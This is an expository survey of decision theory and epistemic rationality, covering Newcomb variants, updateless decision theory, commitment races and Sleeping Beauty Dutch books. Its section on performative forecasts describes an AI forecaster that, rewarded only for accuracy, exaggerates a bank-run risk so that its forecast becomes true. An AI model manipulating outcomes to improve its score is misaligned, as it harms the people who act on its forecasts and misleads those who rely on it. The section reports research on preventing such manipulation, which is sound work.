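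Konek and Levinstein's view also leaves Emily less accurate than she could be, with an expected error of 2.5 instead of 1. They compare her to someone choosing a birthday present for a partner. Buying socks and slipping the partner a pill that makes her want socks might match the gift to her wishes more reliably than paying attention to what she wants, but they think it is the wrong way to get a match. Another drawback is that sometimes no credence is rational. If Alice is certain to be promoted when her credence that she will be is below 50%, and certain not to be otherwise, she will always have reason to prefer a different credence. Konek and Levinstein accept this, and argue that practical rationality has similar dilemmas.

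Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, draws a more radical conclusion from a case much like Bob's. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her confidence that she can do it. If the student wants only accuracy, she should become certain one way or the other. But the teacher's information favors neither success nor failure, so it seems reasonable for the student to stay 50% confident. She might even have good evidence, such as a brain scan, that she is the sort of person who will be unsure. Carr also finds it odd to suppose that the same evidence could support certainty of success and certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

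Carr points out that Greaves and Wallace's argument for conditionalization relied on a different way of calculating expected accuracy. It averages over the possible states using the person's current probabilities, and ignores what adopting a credence would cause or indicate. A student who is now 50% confident of success calculates an expected error of 0.25 for staying at 50% and 0.5 for becoming certain. The method sensibly favors staying at 50%, but the 0.5 can't be a forecast of her error if she became certain, because she knows that she would then succeed and her error would be zero.

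Carr still prefers this method, and concludes that rational belief follows the evidence even when other beliefs would be more accurate. On this view, epistemic decision theorists can no longer say that people should conditionalize because it is the best way to have accurate beliefs, so they need another reason to care about the quantity that conditionalizing maximizes. Carr also doubts that separating acts from states solves the problem. If the student jumps from 50% confidence to certainty, her new state is coherent and accurate, and the only thing wrong with it is how she got there. By Konek and Levinstein's test, certainty is as rational for her as any other credence.

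Strict propriety is also in doubt. If the student takes account of what her beliefs cause, and her credence is strictly between 0 and 1, she will expect certainty to score better on any reasonable score. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, argue that epistemic decision theorists have conflated two projects, and that propriety cannot be a norm of epistemic decision theory as they think that theory should be understood. Without strict propriety, the accuracy version of Good's theorem loses the premise that the credences a person will have after looking are the best available to her.

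### An evidentialist who only wants to be right

Inquiries should get credit for their effects even if beliefs should not, because inquiring is an act. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that it is natural to judge acts of inquiry by how accurate they will make us. For example, a responsible scientist will put off a quick test that would destroy the only sample and rule out a better test later.

An evidentialist may refuse to look at evidence even if all she wants is accurate beliefs. Suppose a psychologist has predicted, with perfect accuracy, whether she will take a free glimpse of a coin in a box. He placed the coin heads up if he predicted that she would not look, and tossed it if he predicted that she would. A glimpse identifies the upper side correctly 80% of the time.

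If she doesn't look, she can be certain that the coin is heads up, and she will be right. If she looks, her expected error is 0.16, as in the earlier example. An evidentialist therefore doesn't look. A causalist who thinks she is equally likely to look or not gives heads an overall probability of 75%. She knows that if she doesn't look she will become certain of heads, and she now thinks there is a 25% chance that this certainty would be completely wrong. She expects an error of 0.25 from not looking and 0.16 from looking, so she looks.

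As in Viewcomb, the people who refuse to look do better, and here they are always right. A causalist will reply that the psychologist gave them an easier question. But here the evidentialist has no later choice to protect from her own future reasoning. She avoids the glimpse because avoiding it is evidence that it is easy to be right about the coin.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasters often have the same problem as Bob and Alice, because people act on forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. When this assumption fails, paying forecasters for accuracy can give them a reason to manipulate events. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*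 (Chan, 2022) shows this in a model with two outcomes and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that avoids the problem in that model.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied the problem more generally. They were partly concerned with proposals for "oracle" AI systems, which would only make forecasts and might therefore be safer than systems that act. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once she has made it. If *f*(*p*) is the probability of an event after she forecasts *p*, then *p* is a fixed point when *f*(*p*) = *p*.

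In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. The probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so there are three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. The first and last have an expected squared error of 0.09 and the middle one has 0.24. But the system can do better than any of them by announcing that a run is certain. This makes a run 94.6% likely and reduces the expected error to 0.054. A system rewarded only for its Brier score would therefore exaggerate the danger and help to cause a run, although an honest forecast of 10% was available.

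A forecaster can gain by exaggerating because the penalty for a small misstatement is very small. With the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the difference between her forecast and the true probability. The benefit of making the event more predictable grows in proportion to how far she shifts its probability, so it exceeds the penalty when the shift is small enough. Suppose the only honest forecast is 30%, and each percentage point she adds or subtracts moves the true probability a fifth of a point in the same direction. She scores best by forecasting about 23%, which makes the true probability about 29%.

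Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen with any strictly proper score, even when the forecast has limited influence and there is exactly one honest forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, using a quadratic score equivalent to Brier's. The Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

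For events with two outcomes, the right proper scoring rule can make the best forecast as close to honest as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast influences the event. But such a rule must make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others, and this disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. One might have to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest ones.

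The alternative is to stop the forecaster from choosing a forecast for its effects. Oesterheld and colleagues consider training procedures that treat the probability produced by the last forecast as fixed while adjusting the next one. This resembles Carr's preferred way of evaluating beliefs, because the forecast gets no credit for making itself true. Under suitable conditions, repeated adjustments lead to an honest forecast. Prediction markets can have a similar effect if each trader is too small to move the price much.

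More than one forecast can be honest, and honesty does not determine which one a system reaches. In the bank example, if each new forecast equals the probability that the previous forecast produced, a system that starts below 60% will settle at 10%, and one that starts above 60% will settle at 90%. The bank's prospects therefore depend on the first forecast, even though neither system is trying to cause or prevent a run.

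A conditional forecast may avoid some of this influence. Announcing that a bank run is likely can change how many depositors withdraw their money, but it may not change how likely the bank is to fail if a given number withdraw. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* extends the theory of scoring rules to conditional forecasts.

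## Does choosing a whole plan in advance make information harmless?

Many of the agents who refused free information did so because of what they expected to do with it. They chose one step at a time and predicted their later choices. An agent could instead decide, before looking, what she will do after each thing she might see, and then do it. Choosing a whole plan this way can remove the evidentialist's reason for not looking in Viewcomb, but only under certain conditions.

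### A larger menu

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a principle they call Conditionality, according to which a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so for free. Suppose Alice can bet on heads or on tails for the next toss of a coin that may be biased. If she can make her bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow, she has four plans. She can bet on heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or the reverse, or heads either way, or tails either way. The last two are the bets she already had, so she has gained two options and lost none.

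In general, a plan *f* picks an act for each possible answer. For every act *a* there is a plan *f*ₐ that picks *a* whatever the answer is. If *f*ₐ is worth the same as *a*, then

max_f V(f) ≥ maxₐ V(fₐ) = maxₐ V(a).

The proof relies only on the fact that the best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any subset. V can be any measure of value, so Conditionality doesn't require people to maximize expected utility. A person with Allais's preferences who favours a guaranteed million loses nothing from information about the winning ticket if she can plan to take the million whatever she learns.

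The answers have to form a partition. Someone who plans to buy a car if it is Japanese but not if it has four-wheel drive can't carry out her plan for a Toyota Land Cruiser, and has no plan for a Citroën 2CV.

Alice never has to learn which metal is in the coin, because she could program a computer to place her bet according to it. Looking and then choosing gives her the same result as the best plan only if looking tells her the answer and she then does what she would have planned. A glance at the unmarked clock doesn't answer any question in this way. In Viewcomb, looking does tell the evidentialist the answer, but she then departs from the plan she would have chosen.

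Ye objects in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that Conditionality is too weak, because someone who decides at once already makes her act depend on the answer to a trivial question, such as whether a double-headed coin will land heads. The objection seems too harsh, since the proof also covers informative questions. But unlike Conditionality, Ye's alternative can rank two imperfect sources. Under this alternative, a more informative source is never worse for an agent who is certain to follow the plan that was best beforehand. One source is more informative than another if adding noise to the first source's reports would reproduce the second's.

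For example, suppose one weather forecast is right 90% of the time and another 80%. A person with the better forecast can imitate the worse one by following it with probability 7/8 and doing the opposite with probability 1/8, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. She can therefore achieve anything she could have achieved with the worse forecast.

Ye's principle even covers a version of the unmarked clock with four positions. Suppose a person glances at the clock and has an 80% chance of correctly identifying what she has seen. If she then bets on "odd" or "even", whichever she thinks more likely, she loses 40 cents on average, because the glance misleads her. She gains 20 cents on average if she plans beforehand to bet against her later opinion.

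*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, October 2026) applies similar reasoning to whole trees of decisions, including those of people who forget what they have seen. If such a person becomes able to tell apart two situations she used to confuse, all her old plans are still available, so her best plan can't get worse. Berker and colleagues also measure how much better it can get. In one of their examples, chance puts her in one of five situations arranged in a ring. Each pair of neighbours requires opposite choices at a point where she can't remember which of the two she is in, so no plan succeeds in more than two of the five situations. Remembering would let her succeed in all five, so it can multiply her expected payoff by 2.5.

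### What an evidentialist has to add

In these trees, the chances don't depend on the agent's plan, and Ye sets aside cases in which acts are evidence about the world. Ahmed and Salow define an act as a function that assigns a prize to every possible world, so "heads whatever the weather" and "heads" are the same act. An evidentialist can't assume these are the same act, because doing *a* after looking may provide different evidence than doing *a* without looking, even if the prizes are the same.

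She therefore needs a further condition, that "do *a* whatever I see" carries the same news as simply doing *a*:

P(K | fₐ) = P(K | a) for every state K.

Then V(*f*ₐ) = V(*a*), and the proof works. This only needs to hold for the act she would choose without looking. A causalist meets the condition if looking has no effect on the states, because she uses P(K) for both. This fits Maher's result that a causalist who can control her later choices never refuses a free observation.

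The condition fails for the psychologist who tosses his coin only for people who will look, and otherwise leaves it heads up. Suppose the evidentialist wins $1 for correctly naming the side facing up. If she doesn't look, she can say "heads" and be sure to win. If she looks, saying "heads" regardless is worth 50 cents, and her best plan, trusting the 80% reliable glimpse, is worth 80 cents. By EDT's standards, she should still refuse to look, however firmly she can keep to a plan.

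### Viewcomb with a plan

In Viewcomb, the condition holds if the predictor is as accurate about people who look as about people who don't. Suppose it is 90% reliable about anyone who will take the same number of boxes whatever she sees. For the other two plans, let *x* be the chance that the predictor fills the opaque box.

| Plan after looking | Box full | Box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
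| Take one box regardless | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Take both regardless | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 + $999,000*x* |
| Both if full, one if empty | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,001,000*x* |

Taking one box whatever she sees is worth $900,000 to the evidentialist, the same as taking one box without looking. If this is the best plan, looking is worth $0 to her. It was worth −$799,000 when she expected to take both boxes after looking.

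Whether one-boxing regardless of what one sees is the best plan depends on *x*. The predictor's 90% reliability doesn't determine *x*, because someone who takes only the opaque box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty makes any prediction true, and someone who does the opposite makes any prediction false. If the predictor filled the box for more than about 90% of the people who follow one of these two plans, that plan would be better than always one-boxing, and looking would have positive value.

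A full description of the problem therefore has to cover these people. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, does so for a similar case in which both boxes are transparent. He excludes anyone whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible. If someone's dispositions would make either prediction correct, he assumes that the predictor leaves the box empty. Under these rules, the best plan is to one-box whatever the boxes contain.

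### How could she keep to the plan?

An evidentialist who has looked will want to take both boxes, so something has to make her stick to one. Meacham distinguishes two kinds of binding. An agent might have extra options, each of which takes her straight to the outcome of some future course of action, or she might have extra willpower. Only the first helps someone who always follows EDT, because she can't use willpower to keep to a plan that EDT tells her to abandon after looking.

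Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational people who can't bind themselves will do badly in some situations. In their best-known case, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the last. She gains by accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others, but loses Eden if she accepts infinitely many. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number, she would do well. Meacham takes their argument to imply that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

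This principle would help evidentialists a great deal. With transparent boxes, they would bind themselves to one-boxing beforehand. In the baseball case, they would bind themselves to backing the Yankees before hearing any announcement, and would do as well as causalists. Meacham nevertheless rejects the principle, comparing it to earlier attempts to excuse a theory's bad results on the grounds that people who can randomize avoid them. A person who can't bind herself still needs advice, and she can reasonably complain if the advice leaves her poorer.

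Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended, requires no outside device. A resolute agent follows her plan because she adopted it, even if she would now prefer something else. In Ye's account, defenders of resolute choice find it inconsistent to judge that one should do *a* if *e* happens, and then not do *a* when *e* happens. Those who favour step-by-step choice object that resoluteness may require people to choose against their present preferences. Ye suggests that the disagreement may depend on whether an agent is one person extended over time or a series of momentary selves with separate interests.

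Under Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, the agent should follow the strategy that would have been best by her initial probabilities, the ones she had before she received any evidence, even if she never adopted that strategy as a plan. Someone who first hears of Viewcomb with the empty box already open in front of her has had no chance to bind herself or form a resolution, but the theory can still recommend that she take one box.

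Updateless decision theory applies much the same idea to the design of AI systems. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines a program that knows its own source code and receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data. It doesn't revise its probabilities in light of the input. It asks how well things would go, by its original probabilities, if its code returned one output or another for that input. In a later version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out, the program first chooses the whole mapping *f* from inputs to outputs with the highest value of

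EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E).

Here *E* is a way the world might go, U(*E*) is its utility, and M(*f*, *E*) is the program's estimate of how likely *E* is if it implements *f*. The program then returns the output that *f* assigns to its input.

An updateless agent can still use evidence. Wei Dai describes a program that must predict each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls. After one red ball, the best mapping from past draws to predictions gives the next ball a 4/9 chance of being red, as conditionalization would. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, notes that updating and choosing a policy lead to the same behaviour in normal problems but may lead to different behaviour in problems like Newcomb's.

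| Approach | What keeps the agent to the plan | Probabilities used to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | An option that settles her later choices | Hers when she binds herself |
| Resolute choice | Her own resolve | Hers when she adopts the plan |
| Cohesive decision theory | Her standard of rationality | Her initial ones |
| Updateless decision theory | The agent's decision procedure | The agent's prior |

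All four require a point of view from which the observation is still uncertain. Meacham imagines someone whose initial probabilities already reflect what is in both boxes. Even if she is an evidentialist who can commit to a plan in advance, she takes both boxes, because she never expected to get more money by one-boxing.

### Could a causalist be the prediction?

A causalist who chooses a whole plan in advance will still take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem if the predictor made its prediction before she started planning. Suppose it made the prediction before she was born. As Meacham points out, nothing she binds herself to now could influence that prediction.

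Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether she could reach the best advance plan by changing her self-locating beliefs instead. Suppose the predictor works by simulating her, and she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. If she thinks the two are equally likely, one-boxing is better by

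0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

A predictor that is right 75% of the time could toss a coin to decide whether to simulate her or fill the box at random. Her problem then resembles Sleeping Beauty's, because she chooses twice if she is simulated and once if she isn't. If she counts every moment equally, she is one-third confident that she is the simulation, and one-boxing is better by about $332,667. If she reasons like those who answer one-half in Sleeping Beauty, she is one-quarter confident, and one-boxing is better by $249,250.

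Cooper and colleagues explore how far this method extends by considering agents who can randomize and by letting other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Theodora chooses twice. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Dorothea can reproduce this formula by supposing that, for each choice, Theodora runs three simulations of her, copies the majority five-sixths of the time, and does the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated choices and one real one, so by the rule that counts every moment equally, Dorothea is one-seventh confident that she is the real Dorothea.

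Exact simulations of this kind exist only when the formula is a suitable polynomial. If the formula is only continuous, Cooper and colleagues prove that a series of simulation models can approximate the real problem as closely as one likes, and that their best plans approach the real best plans. If it is differentiable, they construct a rule for self-locating belief under which CDT permits every best advance plan. CDT may permit worse policies too, so a causalist won't necessarily choose the best one. They also show that no reasonable rule of this kind works for some problems with sudden jumps.

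In their basic model, the agent's policy can't vary with the state she is in, so these theorems don't directly settle what a causalist should do after looking into a box. The method also requires her to take seriously that she might be a simulation, which is hard if the predictor only examined her DNA. Cooper and colleagues suggest she should perhaps identify with anything she believes will act exactly as she does.

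### Paying for what might have happened

The best-known objection to plan-level choice is counterfactual mugging, a case Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. An honest and very accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor asks for the money.

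| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Agent who would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent pays if the predictor is perfect. She also pays if it is imperfect, as long as being a payer raises her chance of getting the $10,000 after tails by more than one percentage point. Evidentialists and causalists who update on the coin landing heads refuse to pay, because they know they will get nothing in return. Beforehand, both would have wanted to commit to paying.

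This also gives them a reason to avoid information. Suppose an agent can write down whether she will pay if a coin lands heads, either before or after she learns the result, and the predictor foresees what she will write. If she writes her answer before learning the result, she agrees to pay, which has an expected value of $4,950. If she learns the result first, she will refuse after heads, so she gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. She would therefore give up almost $4,950 to avoid learning the result until she had written her answer. An updateless agent wouldn't give up anything to avoid it, since she would agree to pay in either case.

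A critic would say that the updateless agent is giving away $100 for the sake of something that didn't happen. The transparent boxes raise the same difficulty. With a 90% reliable predictor, one in ten people who one-box regardless of what they see will find the million-dollar box empty, leave the visible $1,000 behind, and go home with nothing. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticizes a related theory for recommending one-boxing here. It grants that one-boxers usually leave with a million, but holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more.

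A planner can reply that EDT and CDT don't always recommend themselves. Meacham considers agents who are sure that they will conditionalize, keep the same desires and follow their theory. Even such an evidentialist, if she expects to face transparent boxes, would rather follow a rule of taking only one. Her preference is evidence that the rule is good to have, but following it may still be irrational once she can see the boxes.

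Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines two ways to close this gap. One is to argue that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision. The other is to evaluate procedures for deliberating instead of single acts, and to argue that following a beneficial procedure is rational even when it goes against one's present preferences. Someone unconvinced by both could accept the view in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* that keeping such plans is a matter of cooperating with one's past self, which is separate from decision theory.

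### What if the prior is bad?

How well an updateless agent does depends on the probabilities she plans with. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn’t solve most problems*, argues that this dependence is especially dangerous when several such agents meet. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. Going straight while the other swerves is worth 10, swerving is worth 0, and a crash is worth −50 to each driver. A driver who waits to see what the other will do, and swerves if necessary, gives the other a reason to commit to going straight. She may therefore want to commit first, before learning anything about the other driver.

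A driver who commits to going straight expects to gain if she thinks the other driver is more than five-sixths likely to swerve. If two drivers each put this chance at 90%, each values the commitment at 4, so both commit and crash. Soto calls such contests commitment races. Each driver would have done better to learn more first, but given her prior, learning more seemed likely to make her lose.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that an updateless agent doesn't refuse to learn. She reacts to each piece of information as her past self would have wanted, so "you should never need to remain ignorant of anything." Soto agreed, and said that he had sometimes caricatured such agents as scared of information. But he objects that an agent must decide in advance which of her acts will depend on which facts, and no rule for deciding this is right for every set of beliefs. If she lets her acts depend on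 more facts, she can respond better to some situations, but other agents may exploit her. Agents with different priors will decide this differently and may fail to coordinate.

Both can be right. Conditionality guarantees that a planner won't expect to lose by having more plans available. But she bases this expectation on her prior, and if that prior is badly mistaken, the plan she chooses may be disastrous.

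Another commenter suggested that an agent should update on the results of her own calculations but not on her observations. She would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. But in a version of counterfactual mugging that depends on a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, she would refuse to pay once she had worked out the digit. The commenter was willing to accept that loss. Soto doubted that the line between calculation and observation is sharp, and that every other agent would respect it.

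### When others react to what she knows

Choosing a whole plan in advance can't protect an agent from people who treat her differently just because she has information. Someone might offer $100 to anyone who hasn't opened an envelope. If the contents are worth less than $100 to her, no plan for using them makes opening it worthwhile. Yudkowsky also allows this exception, though he expects that agents who punish others for learning will usually end up worse off themselves.

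Information can also harm a planner because other people may react to what they expect her to do with it. Berker and colleagues note that their guarantee for a lone planner doesn't extend to games. In Osborne's game with ε at 0.1, player 2's payoff falls from 2 to 0.3 when player 1 knows that player 2 has learned the state.

If player 1 could see her plan, and knew that she would keep to it, she could avoid this loss by planning to play L whatever she learned. He would still choose B, and she would still get 2. She could even gain from the information by planning to use it slightly less than half the time, at random. B would remain his better choice, and she would average almost 2.5. But if he can see only that she is informed, he will choose T, because he will expect her to use what she knows. Keeping to L would then give her 0.2, less than the 0.3 she would get by using the information.

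## Is the fault in evidentialism or in updating?

In Viewcomb, an evidentialist who decides step by step pays not to look in the box, while one who chooses a whole plan before observing anything, and then keeps to it, looks for free. Both follow EDT, so EDT alone can't explain the fee. To find out what does, the table compares evidentialists and causalists who choose in each of these two ways. The last case is Finkelstein's experiment, in which looking in one box is a sign that the coin in another is heads up.

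| Case | Evidentialist, step by step | Causalist, step by step | Evidentialist with a plan | Causalist with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewcomb | Pays up to $799,000 not to look | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | Pays up to $3,000 not to look | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Torture | Pays $1 to rig the light | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
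| XOR Blackmail | Pays $100 million | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Finkelstein's coin bet | Looks | Gives up as much as 0.5 not to look | Looks | Has no reason to refuse |

The step-by-step evidentialist refuses to look in the first two cases because of what she would do afterwards. She pays in Torture (if she counts every red-light moment equally) and in XOR Blackmail because paying is a sign that disaster is less likely. She looks in Finkelstein's box because looking is a sign that she will win the bet.

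The step-by-step causalist gives no weight to such signs, so she keeps her money in the first four cases. But in Finkelstein's experiment, she knows that looking would lead her to accept a bet she now thinks is bad, so she doesn't look.

In Viewcomb, an evidentialist with a plan can look and then take one box whatever she sees. This is worth $900,000, the same as taking one box without looking. In Newcomb Coin Toss, the chance of a check is 50% under every plan. So a plan is worth $1,000 minus $3,000 times the chance that it leads her to buy, and she does best to look and never buy. In Torture and XOR Blackmail, a plan to pay costs money without making torture or a scandal less likely. Looking and then betting on Finkelstein's coin is worth 0.7.

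The planning causalist agrees about Newcomb Coin Toss, Torture and XOR Blackmail. In Viewcomb, she plans to take both boxes if the predictor has already made its prediction, and one box if it hasn't. Neither plan would be worth more if she didn't look. She can also look in Finkelstein's box and plan to decline the bet. That plan is worth 0, the same as not looking.

So neither planner pays or refuses in any of the five cases. But planners do in some other cases. For example, the psychologist who leaves his coin heads up only for people who won't look gives even a planning evidentialist a reason not to look.

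### When does an agent refuse to look?

Let *b* be the best act without looking, *g* the plan an agent would carry out if she looked, and V her present way of valuing plans, whether evidential or causal. For a step-by-step chooser, the value of looking is V(*g*). She refuses to look when V(*b*) is greater than V(*g*), and the difference is the most she would pay to avoid looking. That difference is $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000 in Viewcomb, $1,000 − (−$2,000) = $3,000 in Newcomb Coin Toss, and 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 for the causalist in Finkelstein's experiment.

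Suppose that doing *b* whatever she sees is worth as much to her as doing *b* unseen. The best plan, *f\**, is then worth at least V(*b*), so a refusal implies

V(f\*) ≥ V(b) > V(g).

She therefore refuses only if she expects her updated self to depart from the plan she now ranks highest. The departure must also be bad enough, because she will still look if *g* is worse than *f\** but better than *b*.

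This condition also covers people who expect to give in to temptation or to reason badly. An evidentialist expects neither, so her departure needs another explanation. She values a plan *f* at

V(f) = Σₑ P(e | f) V(f | e),

where V(*f* | *e*) is the value of following the plan given that she sees *e*. Her updated self has already seen *e*, so she maximizes V(*f* | *e*) and ignores the weights P(*e* | *f*). This does no harm if the weights are the same for every plan. In Viewcomb, however, taking one box is $1,000 worse after either result, but it makes the good result 90% likely instead of 10%. For the causalist in Finkelstein's experiment, the weights on the states change instead, because she replaces P(*K*) with P(*K* | look) once she has looked.

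XOR Blackmail fits the same formula. Once the message has arrived, paying is better by $50 million, but a plan to pay makes the message arrive 99.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a plan to refuse. A step-by-step evidentialist who foresaw this would pay up to $99.6 million to have the message blocked.

### Why does John pay?

John's payment itself departs from the best plan and does not protect any later choice. It is appealing because it changes what the light is evidence for.

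This is easiest to see in the version of Torture with bright and dim lights, also from Isaacs and Levinstein. Each prisoner sees exactly one dim light, which is either red or green. The table shows how many of 200 prisoners, half of them facing torture, would see each colour.

| Dim light | Facing torture if nobody pays | Facing torture if everyone who sees red pays |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 90 of 100 (90%) | 94.5 of 109 (86.7%) |
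| Green | 10 of 100 (10%) | 5.5 of 91 (6%) |
| All prisoners | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Whichever colour the dim light is, prisoners with a policy of paying are less likely to face torture than prisoners without one, yet the two policies lead to the same amount of torture. This is Simpson's paradox again. Rigging the device moves nine prisoners from the green row to the red row. Half of them face torture, which is a higher proportion than in the green row and a lower one than in the red row, so moving them reduces the percentage who face torture in both rows. A hospital could likewise raise the survival rates on two wards by moving patients from one to the other, without curing anyone.

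John considers only the red row, because he has already seen a red light. If he also took account of how paying changes his chance of being in that row, the benefit would disappear. He therefore makes the same kind of choice as the evidentialist who, in Viewcomb, looks and then takes both boxes. Both do what looks best given their evidence, and ignore how their policy affects which evidence they are likely to have.

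### Counting the same evidence twice

Another diagnosis is that an evidentialist who updates counts some evidence twice. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) discusses an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An agent thinks a mathematical claim is 50% likely to be true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time then reports that the claim is true. Christiano thinks she should now bet like someone who is 99% confident, but an updating evidentialist may bet at much more extreme odds.

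Suppose 100 copies of her live far apart and each consults her own calculator. If the claim is true, 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, one does. Each copy who sees "true" may take a bet that wins $1 if the claim is true and loses a stake of *s* dollars if it is false. She cares about the copies' total winnings, and she is sure that every copy who sees "true" will choose as she does.

After updating, she is 99% confident of the claim. She also reasons that if it is true, 99 copies will win, and if it is false, only one will lose. She values accepting at

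0.99 × 99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 × *s* = 98.01 − 0.01*s*,

so she would risk up to $9,801 to win $1. But before anyone consults a calculator, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 99 − 0.5*s*, which is positive only if the stake is below $99. The calculator's reliability favours the claim by 99 to 1 when she updates, and by another 99 to 1 when she counts the copies whose choices match hers.

| Highest stake she would risk to win $1 | Stays 50% confident | Becomes 99% confident |
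|---|---|---|
| Counts only her own bet | $1 | $99 |
| Counts every copy who sees "true" | $99 | $9,801 |

An evidentialist gets the right answer if she uses the evidence only once, in either of the two ways. Christiano would drop the update. On this view, principles such as simplicity can help determine the probabilities she starts with, but she should not update them before she calculates expected utility.

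The result depends on which copies she counts. Suppose the copies who see "false" get the mirror-image bet against the claim, and she is sure that they too will choose as she does. Then 99 copies win $1 and one loses *s*, whether or not the claim is true. The limit on *s* is again $99, even if she has updated.

### Which rule suits which theory?

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, had already found this pattern in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Let P(W) and N(W) again be the prior probability of world W and the number of moments there with exactly Beauty's present evidence, and let X(W) be what a single bet pays there. If she accepts the bet every time, her average winnings are

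Σ P(W) N(W) X(W).

A causalist counts one bet, while an evidentialist counts all N(W) bets in world W. Halfers, who answer one-half in the Sleeping Beauty problem, weight each world that is still possible by P(W), and thirders, who answer one-third, weight it by P(W)N(W). The value of accepting the bet under each of the four combinations is as follows, leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the choice.

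| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Causalist | Σ P(W) X(W) | Σ P(W) N(W) X(W) |
| Evidentialist | Σ P(W) N(W) X(W) | Σ P(W) N(W)² X(W) |

Causal thirders and evidential halfers count N(W) once, as they should. Evidential thirders count it twice, and causal halfers leave it out. Briggs proves that those who count it once are immune to Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. The proof assumes that Beauty chooses the same way at indistinguishable moments, and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about what she is betting on.

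The other two combinations are vulnerable to Dutch books. The table shows Briggs's Dutch book against evidential thirders, without the tiny bonuses that make each bet slightly attractive.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +15 | −15 |
| Monday | −20 | +5 |
| Tuesday | Asleep | +5 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

When Beauty wakes, an evidential thirder values accepting the second bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × (5 + 5) = 0, so the bonus is enough to make her accept it. Christopher Hitchcock had already constructed a similar Dutch book against halfers, but it works only if they are causalists.

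### A loss under either rule

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, shows that an evidentialist can't avoid a Dutch book just by being a halfer, as Briggs's result might suggest. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. She gets one bet before the experiment and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room.

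| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Monday | −24 | +9 |
| Tuesday | No bet | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

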